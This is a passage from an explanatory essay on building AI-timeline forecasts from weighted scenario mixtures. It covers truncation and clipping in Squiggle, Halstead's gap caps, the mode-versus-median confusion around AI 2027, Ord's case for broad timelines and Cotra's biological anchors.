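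To truncate instead, a forecaster can draw dates and discard those in the past. If she gives the package's bayesnet function a condition and a function that simulates one case, it discards the cases that fail the condition. If each case draws a scenario and then a date from it, this truncates the whole mixture and changes the scenarios' weights. To keep the weights, she has to truncate each scenario's distribution before mixing.

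*Squigglepy* imitates Squiggle, a separate programming language for making estimates, which the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute maintains. Squiggle's *Dist*, a page of its documentation, lists the functions truncate, truncateLeft and truncateRight. Squiggle normally stores a distribution as a large set of random samples. To truncate it, Squiggle filters out the samples beyond the bound, then redraws from the remaining samples to restore the original number. The filtering shows that this is truncation and not clipping. A test in *Added truncate for SampleSet distribution*, a change to Squiggle's code, checks that a truncated normal distribution still sums to 1, but a clipped distribution would also pass that test.

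In Squiggle, the two treatments of the example differ only in the order of the functions, with time in years from the start of 2027:

`mixture(truncateLeft(normal(3, 4), 0), truncateLeft(normal(18, 10), 0))`

`truncateLeft(mixture(normal(3, 4), normal(18, 10)), 0)`

The top line gives 49.5% by 2035 and the bottom line 45.5%, apart from random error. Neither line specifies weights, so Squiggle makes them equal. That is correct here but a risky default for a forecaster who has just split one scenario into three. The notation also doesn't carry over to *Squigglepy*, where norm(3, 4) means a normal distribution with a 90% interval from 3 to 4. To get a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, a forecaster has to write norm(mean=3, sd=4).

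Bounds can also matter for a forecast's inputs. Hurford's (now Wildeford's) *METR Timelines Model* uses *Squigglepy* to simulate AGI arrival dates from METR's time horizons. It treats the starting capability, the capability needed for AGI, and the rate of progress as uncertain. As an invented example, if a model of this kind drew the doubling time from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 months and a standard deviation of 3, about 2% of the draws would be negative, which makes no sense. If the forecaster clips the doubling time to a minimum of one month, about 5% of simulated runs will have exactly that doubling time. With ten doublings to go, all of those runs reach AGI after exactly ten months. If the number of doublings also varies, the spike at ten months spreads into a bump, which a reader could easily mistake for a real scenario of very fast progress.

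### Halstead's caps and floor

Brendan Halstead deliberately uses clipping in his forecast for the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026. The project's model simulates many possible futures and calculates when each one reaches two of the project's milestones, the Automated Coder and the later TED-AI. Halstead thought the gap between the two dates was too long in some simulations and too short in others.

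The model's gaps could be too long because it leaves out the automation of hardware research and any unprecedented speed-up in chip production. Halstead thought that including these would make gaps of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore gave each simulated run a maximum gap, drawn with equal probability from no limit, ten years, five years and two years. If a run's gap was longer than its maximum, he shortened it to the maximum. The result is a mixture of four copies of the model's distribution, each with weight 0.25. One is unchanged and the others are clipped at ten, five and two years.

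A run exceeds a given length only if the model's gap is that long and the cap allows it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gap is longer than two years in 40% of runs, longer than five in 25% and longer than ten in 15%. The calculation leaves out his other adjustments.

| Gap longer than | Before the caps | Caps that allow it | After the caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | no limit, 10 years, 5 years | 0.75 × 40% = 30% |
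| 5 years | 25% | no limit, 10 years | 0.50 × 25% = 12.5% |
| 10 years | 15% | no limit | 0.25 × 15% = 3.75% |

The caps also create spikes in the gap's distribution. In this example, 10% of all runs have a gap of exactly two years, 6.25% exactly five, and 3.75% exactly ten. These exact lengths aren't meant as predictions, but the spikes have little effect on the final forecast. The date of TED-AI is the date of the Automated Coder plus the gap, and since the Automated Coder's date varies from run to run, the sum has no spikes.

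These caps halve the share of runs with gaps longer than five years, whatever the model's own figures. Whether that makes such gaps "quite unlikely" depends on how common they were before the caps. In the invented example, one run in eight still has a gap longer than five years.

Truncation would have been the wrong choice because it would also have made fast transitions more likely. Suppose that 24% of runs have a gap of less than a year and 40% have a gap of more than two years. Truncating at two years would remove the slowest 40% of runs and raise the share with a gap of less than a year from 24% to 40%. Automated chip production is a reason to expect slow transitions to go faster than the model predicts, but it is not a reason to think that a transition of under a year is more likely. Clipping shortens the slow runs to the cap and leaves the rest unchanged. It does assume that hardware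 has no effect on gaps shorter than the cap, though hardware would presumably shorten many of them by a smaller amount.

Halstead adjusted the short gaps for a different reason. Real AI research has more steps and interactions than an idealized model can include, and some steps have to happen one after another. Until that update, for example, the model hadn't allowed for the time it takes to retrain AI systems with newly discovered algorithms. He therefore gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month floor on the gap. If 20% of runs had gaps shorter than six months, the floor would reduce this to 15% and put 5% at exactly six months. Assuming that he drew the floor independently of the cap, the full mixture has eight copies: four without a floor, weighted 3/16 each, and four with one, weighted 1/16 each.

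He also reweighted the runs to match his own view of when the Automated Coder would arrive. Reweighting changes how much each run counts but not its dates. Truncation is an extreme case, in which runs beyond the bound get zero weight.

### The far end, and never

A modeler who sets a far bound on a scenario's distribution has to decide what to do with the probability beyond it. Some of it may belong to the never component, which has a weight but no date. A long tail can't replace that component, because the cumulative probability of any normal or lognormal curve approaches 1 over time.

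Software that works with random samples needs a number for every draw, so a forecaster usually has to represent "never" with a very late date, such as the year 10,000. Squiggle's mixture function accepts plain numbers as components, so she can enter that date directly. The percentiles will be correct as long as she reads the date as "never", but the mean will be meaningless, because putting 5% on the year 10,000 adds about 400 years to it.

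Clipping is often harmless at the far end. If a forecaster clips the three-scenario example at the start of 2100, about 11% of the probability falls on that date. She can read the spike as "2100 or later, or never", and the median stays at 10.0 years. An engineer who commented on Cook's post calls the piles of readings at a sensor's limits "end buckets" and says they contain a lot of useful information. The spike at 2100 is useful too, because it gives the chance that the question closes before transformative AI arrives.

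Truncating at 2100 instead means assuming that the milestone arrives by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, gave its dates on a similar assumption, that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) both gave this an 80% chance, but the expert's date was 2050 and the superforecaster's was 2047.

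Multiplying by the probability p of the condition, as in the first section, gives the overall forecast:

F(t) = p · F_T(t).

The overall median is then the date when F_T(t) reaches 0.5/p, which is 62.5% for p = 0.8. If the experts' conditional probability rises steadily between their median and their 75% date, their overall median is around 2057. For superforecasters, the chance of arrival by 2047 is 40%. If p were below one half, there would be no overall median before 2100.

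The remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that exists but that most of the panel doesn't recognize as such, so it isn't the weight of the never component. A forecaster who wants a never component would have to ask about it separately.

The three-scenario example allows these effects to be separated. The never component has a weight of 0.05, and Slow dates after 2100 account for about 6% of the total probability. The median is 10.0 years (January 2037) without any condition, 9.2 years if transformative AI eventually arrives, and about 8.3 years (spring 2035) if it arrives by 2100. Conditioning on arrival by 2100 also changes the weights, as truncating a whole mixture at the present does. Slow falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and Fast rises from 0.35 to 0.40.

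Giving "never" more weight widens the gap between the overall median and the median conditional on arrival this century. Suppose a second forecaster gives "never" 30% and scales the other three weights down in proportion, but otherwise agrees with the first. Her overall median is 18.6 years, compared with 10.0 for the original forecast. Both forecasters have a median of 8.3 years conditional on arrival this century, because that condition excludes "never" and leaves the other three components in the same proportions.

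## How weights and spreads set the median, the near-term odds and the tail

The three-scenario example has a median delay of 10.0 years from the start of 2027. Its 10th percentile is 2.1 years and its 90th is 86, so the 80% interval runs from early 2029 to about 2113. Changing one weight or one spread moves some of these numbers a lot and others very little.

### Which scenario sets which number

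Fast supplies nearly all the early probability. It has a weight of 0.35, so the mixture reaches 10% when Fast alone reaches about 28%, which happens after 2.1 years. Middle and Slow together add less than a tenth of a percentage point by then.

Fast and Middle have almost no probability left after 86 years. Half of the remaining 10% is Never, and the other half is the part of Slow beyond 86 years. The mixture's 90th percentile is therefore almost exactly Slow's 75th percentile.

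The median depends on both Fast and Middle. After ten years, Fast has contributed 34.2 of its 35 percentage points, Middle 15.2 of its 40, and Slow only 0.4 of its 20. The larger Fast's weight, the less Middle has to contribute to reach 50%, and Middle's curve determines how long that takes.

The table changes one thing at a time. A "point" is one percentage point of weight, and the last three columns give delays in years.

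| Version of the example | Arrival within 1 year | Within 3 years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 17.9% | 2.1 | 10.0 | 86 |
| 10 points from Slow to Fast | 1.5% | 22.9% | 1.9 | 7.3 | 53 |
| 5 points from Never to Slow | 1.2% | 17.9% | 2.1 | 10.0 | 62 |
| 5 points from Slow to Never | 1.2% | 17.9% | 2.1 | 10.1 | none |
| Median of Middle 16 years, not 12 | 1.2% | 17.6% | 2.1 | 12.9 | 87 |
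| Spread of Fast 1.0, not 0.6 | 4.8% | 17.9% | 1.7 | 11.0 | 86 |
| Spread of Slow 1.2, not 0.8 | 1.2% | 18.1% | 2.1 | 9.6 | 112 |

Two forecasters can agree on the median and on the odds for the next three years while their 90th percentiles are decades apart. One forecast in the table has no 90th percentile because it includes a 0.10 weight on "never", so its cumulative probability can't rise past 90%.

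### Moving weight from one scenario to another

Suppose the forecaster moves an amount of weight δ from scenario B to scenario A. The new cumulative probability at any date t is

F(t) + δ · (F_A(t) − F_B(t)).

At the old median m, F(m) is 50%, so the new value is 50% plus δ · (F_A(m) − F_B(m)). The new median is earlier if A is the faster scenario. Near m, the cumulative probability rises by the density f(m) each year, so the median has to move by roughly

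shift ≈ −δ · (F_A(m) − F_B(m)) / f(m).

In the example, Fast has reached a cumulative probability of 97.8% by the median, Slow has reached 2.2%, and the density is 2.98% per year. Moving 10 points from Slow to Fast should therefore bring the median forward by 0.10 × (0.978 − 0.022) / 0.0298 = 3.2 years. The actual shift is 2.8 years, from 10.0 to 7.3 after rounding. The rule overshoots because it assumes a constant density, but the density rises to 3.7% per year by the time the median has moved to 7.3 years. The rule is accurate for small changes, with each point moved from Slow to Fast bringing the median forward by about four months.

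Moving weight between Never and Slow hardly affects the median because the cumulative probability of arrival by year 10 is low in both scenarios.

The density matters because the rule divides by it. A second forecaster gives the Middle scenario no weight and Fast and Slow 0.5 each. Her median is also 10.0 years, but it falls in the gap between her scenarios, where the density is only 0.77% per year. The table shows how each forecaster's median changes when she moves 10 points between Fast and Slow.

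| Forecaster | 10 points from Slow to Fast | Original | 10 points from Fast to Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios | 7.3 years | 10.0 years | 13.7 years |
| Fast and Slow only | 5.3 years | 10.0 years | 23.1 years |

Few people could tell by introspection whether they think a scenario is 50% or 60% likely. For the second forecaster, raising that weight alone from 50% to 60% moves the median from 10.0 years to 5.3. If she announced a new median each time she reconsidered, she would seem to have changed her mind dramatically after only a slight change to one weight.

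Her chance of arrival within ten years is much steadier, rising from 50.0% to 59.5% when she moves 10 points to Fast. Moving weight δ from one scenario to another changes the probability of arrival before a fixed date by at most δ, because the gap between two cumulative probabilities is at most 1. A forecaster with widely separated scenarios should therefore report probabilities at a few fixed dates as well as the median.

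The same rule works for other percentiles if the density at that percentile replaces the density at the median. In the three-scenario example, the density at the 90th percentile is less than 0.1% per year, so moving one percentage point of weight from Never to Slow brings that percentile forward from about 86 years to 79. Nobody knows the weight of Never to within one point, so a 90th percentile like this one is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

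### Widening one scenario

Changing a component's spread doesn't move its median, because a lognormal curve has half its probability on each side of the median whatever the spread is. The Fast component gives a 50% chance of arrival within three years whether its spread is 0.6 or 1.0, so the mixture's chance of arrival by then stays at 17.9%.

The odds for the very near future, by contrast, depend mostly on the fast scenario's spread and median. With a spread of 0.6, one year is 1.83 standard deviations below Fast's median on the logarithmic scale, and Fast gives a 3.4% chance of arrival by then. With a spread of 1.0, one year is only 1.10 standard deviations below, and the chance is 13.6%. Multiplying by Fast's weight of 0.35 gives 1.2% and 4.8%. Changing the weight alone couldn't raise 1.2% to 4.8%, since the weight would have to be greater than 1.

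Widening Fast also moves the mixture's median later, from 10.0 to 11.0 years. The wider curve has more probability after year 10 as well as before year 1, so more of the 50% has to come from Middle. Widening Slow moves the mixture's median earlier, to 9.6 years, because Slow's own median is 50 years and a wider curve puts more of its probability before year 10.

A forecaster can judge a spread, σ, more easily by translating it into dates. For a lognormal curve, the 10th percentile is the median divided by e^(1.28σ), and the 90th is the median multiplied by the same factor. If the Fast scenario is true, a spread of 0.6 gives a 10% chance of arrival within 17 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 6.5 years. With a spread of 1.0, those figures become 10 months and 10.8 years. Someone who finds a 10% chance within 10 months absurd, even assuming that AI is about to take over AI research,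 should choose a smaller spread.

### How much of the uncertainty lies between scenarios

The variance of a mixture, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts:

variance = (w₁σ₁² + … + wₙσₙ²) + (w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + … + wₙ(μₙ − μ)²).

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of component i, and μ is the weighted average of the means. The terms in the first bracket measure the uncertainty within each scenario, and those in the second measure how far apart the scenarios are.

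If delays are measured in years, the Slow scenario dominates this calculation. It has the smallest weight of the three dated scenarios, but its long right tail accounts for about 96% of the within-scenario part. The logarithm of the delay works better, with μᵢ as the logarithm of the median delay and σᵢ as the spread. The Never scenario has no date, so the calculation assumes that transformative AI does arrive and rescales the other weights to 0.37, 0.42 and 0.21.

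The logarithms of 3, 12 and 50 are 1.10, 2.48 and 3.91, and their weighted average is 2.27. The within-scenario part is

0.37 × 0.6² + 0.42 × 0.6² + 0.21 × 0.8² = 0.42,

and the between-scenario part is

0.37 × (1.10 − 2.27)² + 0.42 × (2.48 − 2.27)² + 0.21 × (3.91 − 2.27)² = 1.09.

The total variance is 1.51, so the standard deviation is 1.23, about twice the spread of Fast or Middle alone. Roughly 72% of the variance comes from not knowing which scenario is true.

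Splitting the variance into within-scenario and between-scenario parts helps the forecaster decide what to study. If she halved the spread of every scenario, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 1.23 to 1.09. If she found out which scenario was true, it would fall to about 0.65 on average. She should therefore look for evidence that distinguishes the scenarios before refining their curves. The split depends on how she has defined the scenarios, since merging Fast and Middle would turn some of the between-scenario variance into within-scenario variance without changing the total.

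The formula also applies to groups of forecasters. In the Forethought essay, Ord observes that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each have a broad distribution, and that the expert community as a whole has an even broader one. The second bracket is the extra breadth, which comes from the distance between their forecasts.

### One peak or two

A mixture of a fast and a slow scenario can have a single peak, even though the two scenarios have different averages. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) showed this for the combined heights of men and women, which statistics textbooks used to describe as having two peaks. In American survey data for people in their twenties, the averages for men and women were 5.2 inches apart, and the standard deviations were 2.75 inches for women and 2.92 for men.

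A mixture of two normal curves with equal weights and the same standard deviation σ has two peaks only if the means are more than 2σ apart. A normal curve bends downward, like a hilltop, within σ of its mean and upward, like the sides of a valley, farther out. By symmetry, the mixture is level at the midpoint between the means. If the means are more than 2σ apart, the midpoint is more than σ from each, so both curves bend upward there, as does their sum, and the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. If the means are closer together, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, which is the top of a single peak.

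When the weights are unequal, the means must be farther apart to produce two peaks. With equal spreads, Schilling and colleagues find that the means must be 2.44σ apart if the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and 2.72σ apart if they are 0.3 and 0.7. The dip between the peaks is slight when the means are just far enough apart to produce them. Two equal curves must be about 3σ apart to produce a dip of 36%.

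The two normal curves used earlier to explain truncation are centered 15 years apart, at the start of 2030 and the start of 2045, but an equal mixture of them barely has two peaks. The density dips in 2041 to about 2% below the second peak in 2044, which would be hard to notice on a graph.

The density in the three-scenario example has a single peak with a long shoulder. It reaches a maximum of 9.5% per year about 2.1 years from the start and falls to 4.3% by year 6. The decline then slows because the Middle scenario contributes more, and the density takes nearly eight more years to halve again. The Slow scenario is too spread out to add a visible bump.

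On a logarithmic time axis, where each doubling of the delay takes up the same width, Fast and Middle would form two peaks. Their medians are a factor of 4 apart, or 2.3σ on that scale, and their weights are almost equal. The peaks would be at a little under 4 years and a little under 12. The later peak would be higher, and the dip between them would be only about 1% below the lower one. On an axis in ordinary years, the density at each date is divided by the delay, which lowers the later peak so much that only a shoulder remains.

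The second forecaster, who gives Fast and Slow equal weights, has a density with two peaks when plotted in ordinary years. It falls to about 0.6% per year around year 14, then climbs to 0.7% around year 26. Her median was so unstable because it is at 10 years, where the density is falling toward that low point.

All three of the 2023 distributions in Ord's essay have an early peak and a long right tail. Either a single uncertain trend or several quite different scenarios would produce that shape, so a single peak is weak evidence that a forecaster has only one scenario in mind.

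### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a distribution is its peak, the most likely date. When the distribution has a long right tail, the mode comes before the median, often by years. In the three-scenario example, the most likely calendar year is 2029, with a 9.1% chance, while the median is in January 2037. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only 17.9%. The mode also depends on the time axis. The highest peak is two years away on a linear axis and nearly 12 years away on a logarithmic one, while the median is 10.0 years away on both.

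Many people misunderstood a well-known forecast because of the difference between a mode and a median. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent, with most of the action in 2027. They added a note that November explaining that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

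Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they set the story in 2027 because that was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, and all the team members still saw 2027 as at least close to the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander wrote for the launch, gives the same reasons. It says Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had shifted from 2027 to 2028, other team members' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s, and readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That would mean about a one-in-five chance of things moving that quickly, close to the 17.9% chance of arrival by the end of the most likely year in the three-scenario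 example.

A detailed story in which the most likely thing happens at every step isn't a typical future. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picked the most likely outcome for each month would leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 67%. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more such surprises.

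Adding up the most likely duration of each step can also underestimate how long a sequence will take. Suppose five steps must happen one after another, and each has a lognormal duration with a median of one year and a spread of 0.6. The most likely duration of each step is about 0.7 years, so adding these durations gives about 3.5 years. The median for the whole sequence is about 5.7 years, because a step can run over by much more than it can finish early.

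By November 2025, Kokotajlo put his timelines at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as an admission that the scenario had failed. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, and that it was not coming in President Trump's second term. Several newspapers ran stories about a delayed doomsday.

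The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some of the articles had wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others had compared the old modal year with new medians, or with a date from the group's new model. The authors accept that they hadn't given their old medians or their new mode much prominence, which made this mistake easy. Some articles also treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's settings.

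The date displayed on the website came from a single run of the model with every parameter set to its median value, not from the median of many simulated runs. The AI Futures Project warns that the two can differ significantly. The three-scenario example has the same difference. If the forecaster orders her scenarios from fastest to slowest, the weighted median scenario is Middle, which has a median delay of 12 years, but the median of the whole mixture is 10.0 years.

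Kokotajlo's AGI forecast changed less than the headlines suggested. His median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. His mode moved by about one year, from 2027 to 2028. Comparing the old mode with the new median gives a shift of three and a half years. Lifland's median moved further than Kokotajlo's, from 2031 to January 2035.

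Marcus was right that the forecasts had moved later. But a median near 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by then, and Kokotajlo had not ruled out AGI before the end of the presidential term in January 2029. The distribution he published around the time of the clarification, which Ord discusses, still gave it a 28% chance.

Ord thinks that naming any single year invites trouble. Academics may mean the median, but most listeners hear a deadline after which they may complain. If the year passes without incident, they may dismiss whoever named it, or that person's wider community, as discredited. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard about the AI 2027 scenario and so many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction. His point is stronger when a forecast has a low density at its median, because the named year is then unlikely and sensitive to small changes in the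 weights.

### Planning for the whole distribution

Ord's main argument is that people with such a wide distribution should plan for "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about the date for years, so anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that many equally capable people are badly mistaken. The essay appeared in March 2026, and in an August interview with the podcaster Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI and said that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

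He warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because that probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses are still possible.

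Governments should therefore do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. Ord is less sure that people who already work on AI risk should do more to prepare for it, because they may already be betting on early arrival rather than only hedging against it.

If transformative AI arrived as late as 2035, the United States would have had at least one new president, the leading AI companies might be different, and export controls might have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians would lose much of their value, but there would be time for slower projects, such as founding a research field, writing a book or training students.

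A planner can estimate the expected value of a slow project by multiplying its value by the chance that it produces results before transformative AI arrives, which is 1 − F(t) for a project that takes t years. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. In the three-scenario example, a five-year project keeps 69%, a ten-year project 50% and a twelve-year project 45%. Treating the ten-year median as a deadline would instead give the five-year project its full value and the twelve-year project none.

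This calculation assumes that a project is worthless if transformative AI arrives first and that its value otherwise doesn't depend on the date. Ord notes that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favors work that produces results early. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be her best option about half the time after she considers them.

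Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that distributions should be broad, but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks work does more good if AI comes early, because it is easier to plan for a world like the present one and because early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more to prevent. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

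A simple calculation shows where the two disagree. Suppose that a given effort does L times as much good in an early world as in a late one, and that work aimed at one is useless in the other. If early arrival has probability p, focusing on it is better when

L > (1 − p) / p.

L has to be more than 4 if we use Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, and more than 1 if we use Greenblatt's 50%. If half the value of early-focused work carries over to a late world, the thresholds drop to 2 and 0.5. The two probabilities are for different milestones, though, and fully automated AI research would probably come before AI that could take over the world, so some of the gap between 20% and 50% may come from the choice of milestone rather than a disagreement about AI.

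Whether L is large is disputed. People usually argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are working on them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether these reasons are enough. It separates the probability of each timeline from the good that work would do if that timeline came true.

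Other commenters on Ord's essay doubted that work focused on early AI does little harm if AI comes late. One objected that AI companies already use the prospect of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward, which brings it sooner. Another replied that the companies would do this whatever reasons they had. A third thought that people worried about AI risk were hedging poorly against early arrival, because they put too much effort into solving alignment and too little into delaying AI. If efforts to delay AI work, the arrival date depends partly on what people do, so a planner can't treat F(t) as fixed when comparing options.

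## Mixing over the computing power AI might need

In the mixtures so far, each scenario has had its own curve over dates. A forecaster can instead spread her probability over several estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then estimate when developers will be able to afford each amount. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020.

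### From requirements to dates

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The numbers are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose Rᵢ is the number of operations that training would require if scenario i is true, and C(Y) is the number that developers can afford in year Y. Then

probability by year Y = w₁ · P(R₁ ≤ C(Y)) + … + wₙ · P(Rₙ ≤ C(Y)).

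The components are now distributions over how much computing power AI might need, and a single path for C(Y) converts them all into distributions over dates. The possibility that none of the scenarios works has a weight but, like a "never" component, adds nothing to the sum.

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable system with fewer operations. A forecaster can account for this by lowering the requirements each year, or by leaving them fixed and counting effective computation, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some starting year.

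In an invented example, the requirements are centered on 10^29, 10^32 and 10^36 operations, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is for none of these being enough. Each component is lognormal with a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Effective computation is 10^27 in 2026 and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so it reaches 10^32 in 2036. That is two spreads above the center of the first component, exactly at the center of the second, and 2.7 spreads below the center of the third. The probability by 2036 is therefore

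0.3 × 97.7% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 49%.

The table compares this with a case in which growth drops after 2030 to a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, as might happen if money or chips ran short.

| Year | Computation, steady growth | Probability | Computation, slower after 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10^29 | 16% | 10^29 | 16% |
| 2036 | 10^32 | 49% | 10^29.6 | 22% |
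| 2040 | 10^34 | 68% | 10^30 | 26% |
| 2050 | 10^39 | 90% | 10^31 | 37% |

The slowdown moves the median from 2036 to about 2060, although the forecaster hasn't changed her estimate of what transformative AI requires. It also widens each component, because if computation grows by g orders of magnitude a year, a spread of σ orders of magnitude in the requirement becomes a spread of σ/g years in the date. That spread is 3 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

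The example also gives a 2.8% chance that the 10^27 operations available in 2026 are already enough. If transformative AI hasn't arrived, the forecaster should truncate the mixture at 10^27 operations, which lowers the two figures for 2036 to 48% and 20%.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors.

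Her three neural network anchors start from the human brain. She guessed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 operations for each second of human-like thinking, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then used

training operations = F · H · K · P^α.

F is the number of operations per second of thinking and P is the number of parameters. K · P^α is the number of training examples, which she estimated from existing models, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon, or how long a model has to act before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better. That is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for learning a new profession.

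Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her estimates work out at about 10^30 operations per second of horizon, so a horizon of nine hours, near the middle of her medium range, requires about 3 × 10^34 operations.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarizes the different comparisons that the other three anchors use. The table lists all six anchors with the weights from the report. Its last row covers the possibility that training needs more computation than any anchor predicts.

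| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median requirement in 2020 | Median requirement in 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 10^26 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 10% |
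| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 10^34 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^36 | 10% |
| None | | | | 10% |

Cotra set some of these weights by subtraction. She gave a 90% chance that the computing power in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor, so the evolution anchor got the 10% difference. She had already given the four lowest anchors 65% in total, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor. Subtraction works because the anchors are ordered by computing power and each weight is the probability that its anchor describes the *minimum* requirement, so two anchors can't both be right.

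She acknowledged that these weights relied heavily on judgment. She thought someone could defend giving "none" 25%, though not 50%, or giving as little as a third to the long-horizon anchor and those requiring less computing power combined. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because models need many more examples than people do to learn a task.

### Levels already reached, and limits on progress

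The lifetime anchor put substantial probability on amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought that if so little were enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. She therefore removed all probability below 10^23 operations, about what the AI company DeepMind had used to train its *StarCraft* player AlphaStar, for roughly $1 million. She removed a gradually smaller share between 10^23 and 10^27, kept everything above 10^27, and then rescaled each distribution.

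It removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. Cotra rescaled each component separately, which left the weights unchanged, so she lowered the lifetime anchor's weight by hand. She called the evidence almost a factor of two against that anchor, although losing 30% would multiply its weight by only 0.7. The same years of progress arguably also count against the anchors that require the most computation, because deep learning would probably have been less impressive in 2020 if transformative AI still required fifteen orders of magnitude more computation.

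Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. The limit was a reduction of about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. She set higher limits for anchors with larger requirements because they seemed to leave more room for improvement.

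On the supply side, she assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. A dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, and she assumed that this number would double every two and a half years.

Without the report's smoothing, these assumptions give a 2050 budget of about $0.5 trillion at 4 × 10^20 operations per dollar, or 2 × 10^32 operations. By then the medium-horizon requirement has fallen to about 3 × 10^31 operations. The budget is more likely than not to cover each of the four anchors that require the least computation, but the other two still require orders of magnitude more than it can buy. Those four carry 65% of the weight, so the mixture's probability reaches one half around 2050.

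Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These dates are for when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. Developers might also need more data or time to make the model reliable, or they might find a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that these factors roughly canceled out and rounded the median to 2050. The most aggressive and most conservative medians she found plausible were 2040 and 2080.

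The curve flattens late in the century because, as *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes, algorithms reach their limit after about 45 years and computing prices after about 50, leaving only GDP growth to add computation. The chance that the evolution anchor is affordable therefore stays near 50% from about 2090. Cotra also assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors worked, so her "none" covers both late arrival and no arrival.

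### The 2022 revision and the years since

In August 2022 Cotra published new personal forecasts, shown here with those from 2020.

| Probability of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

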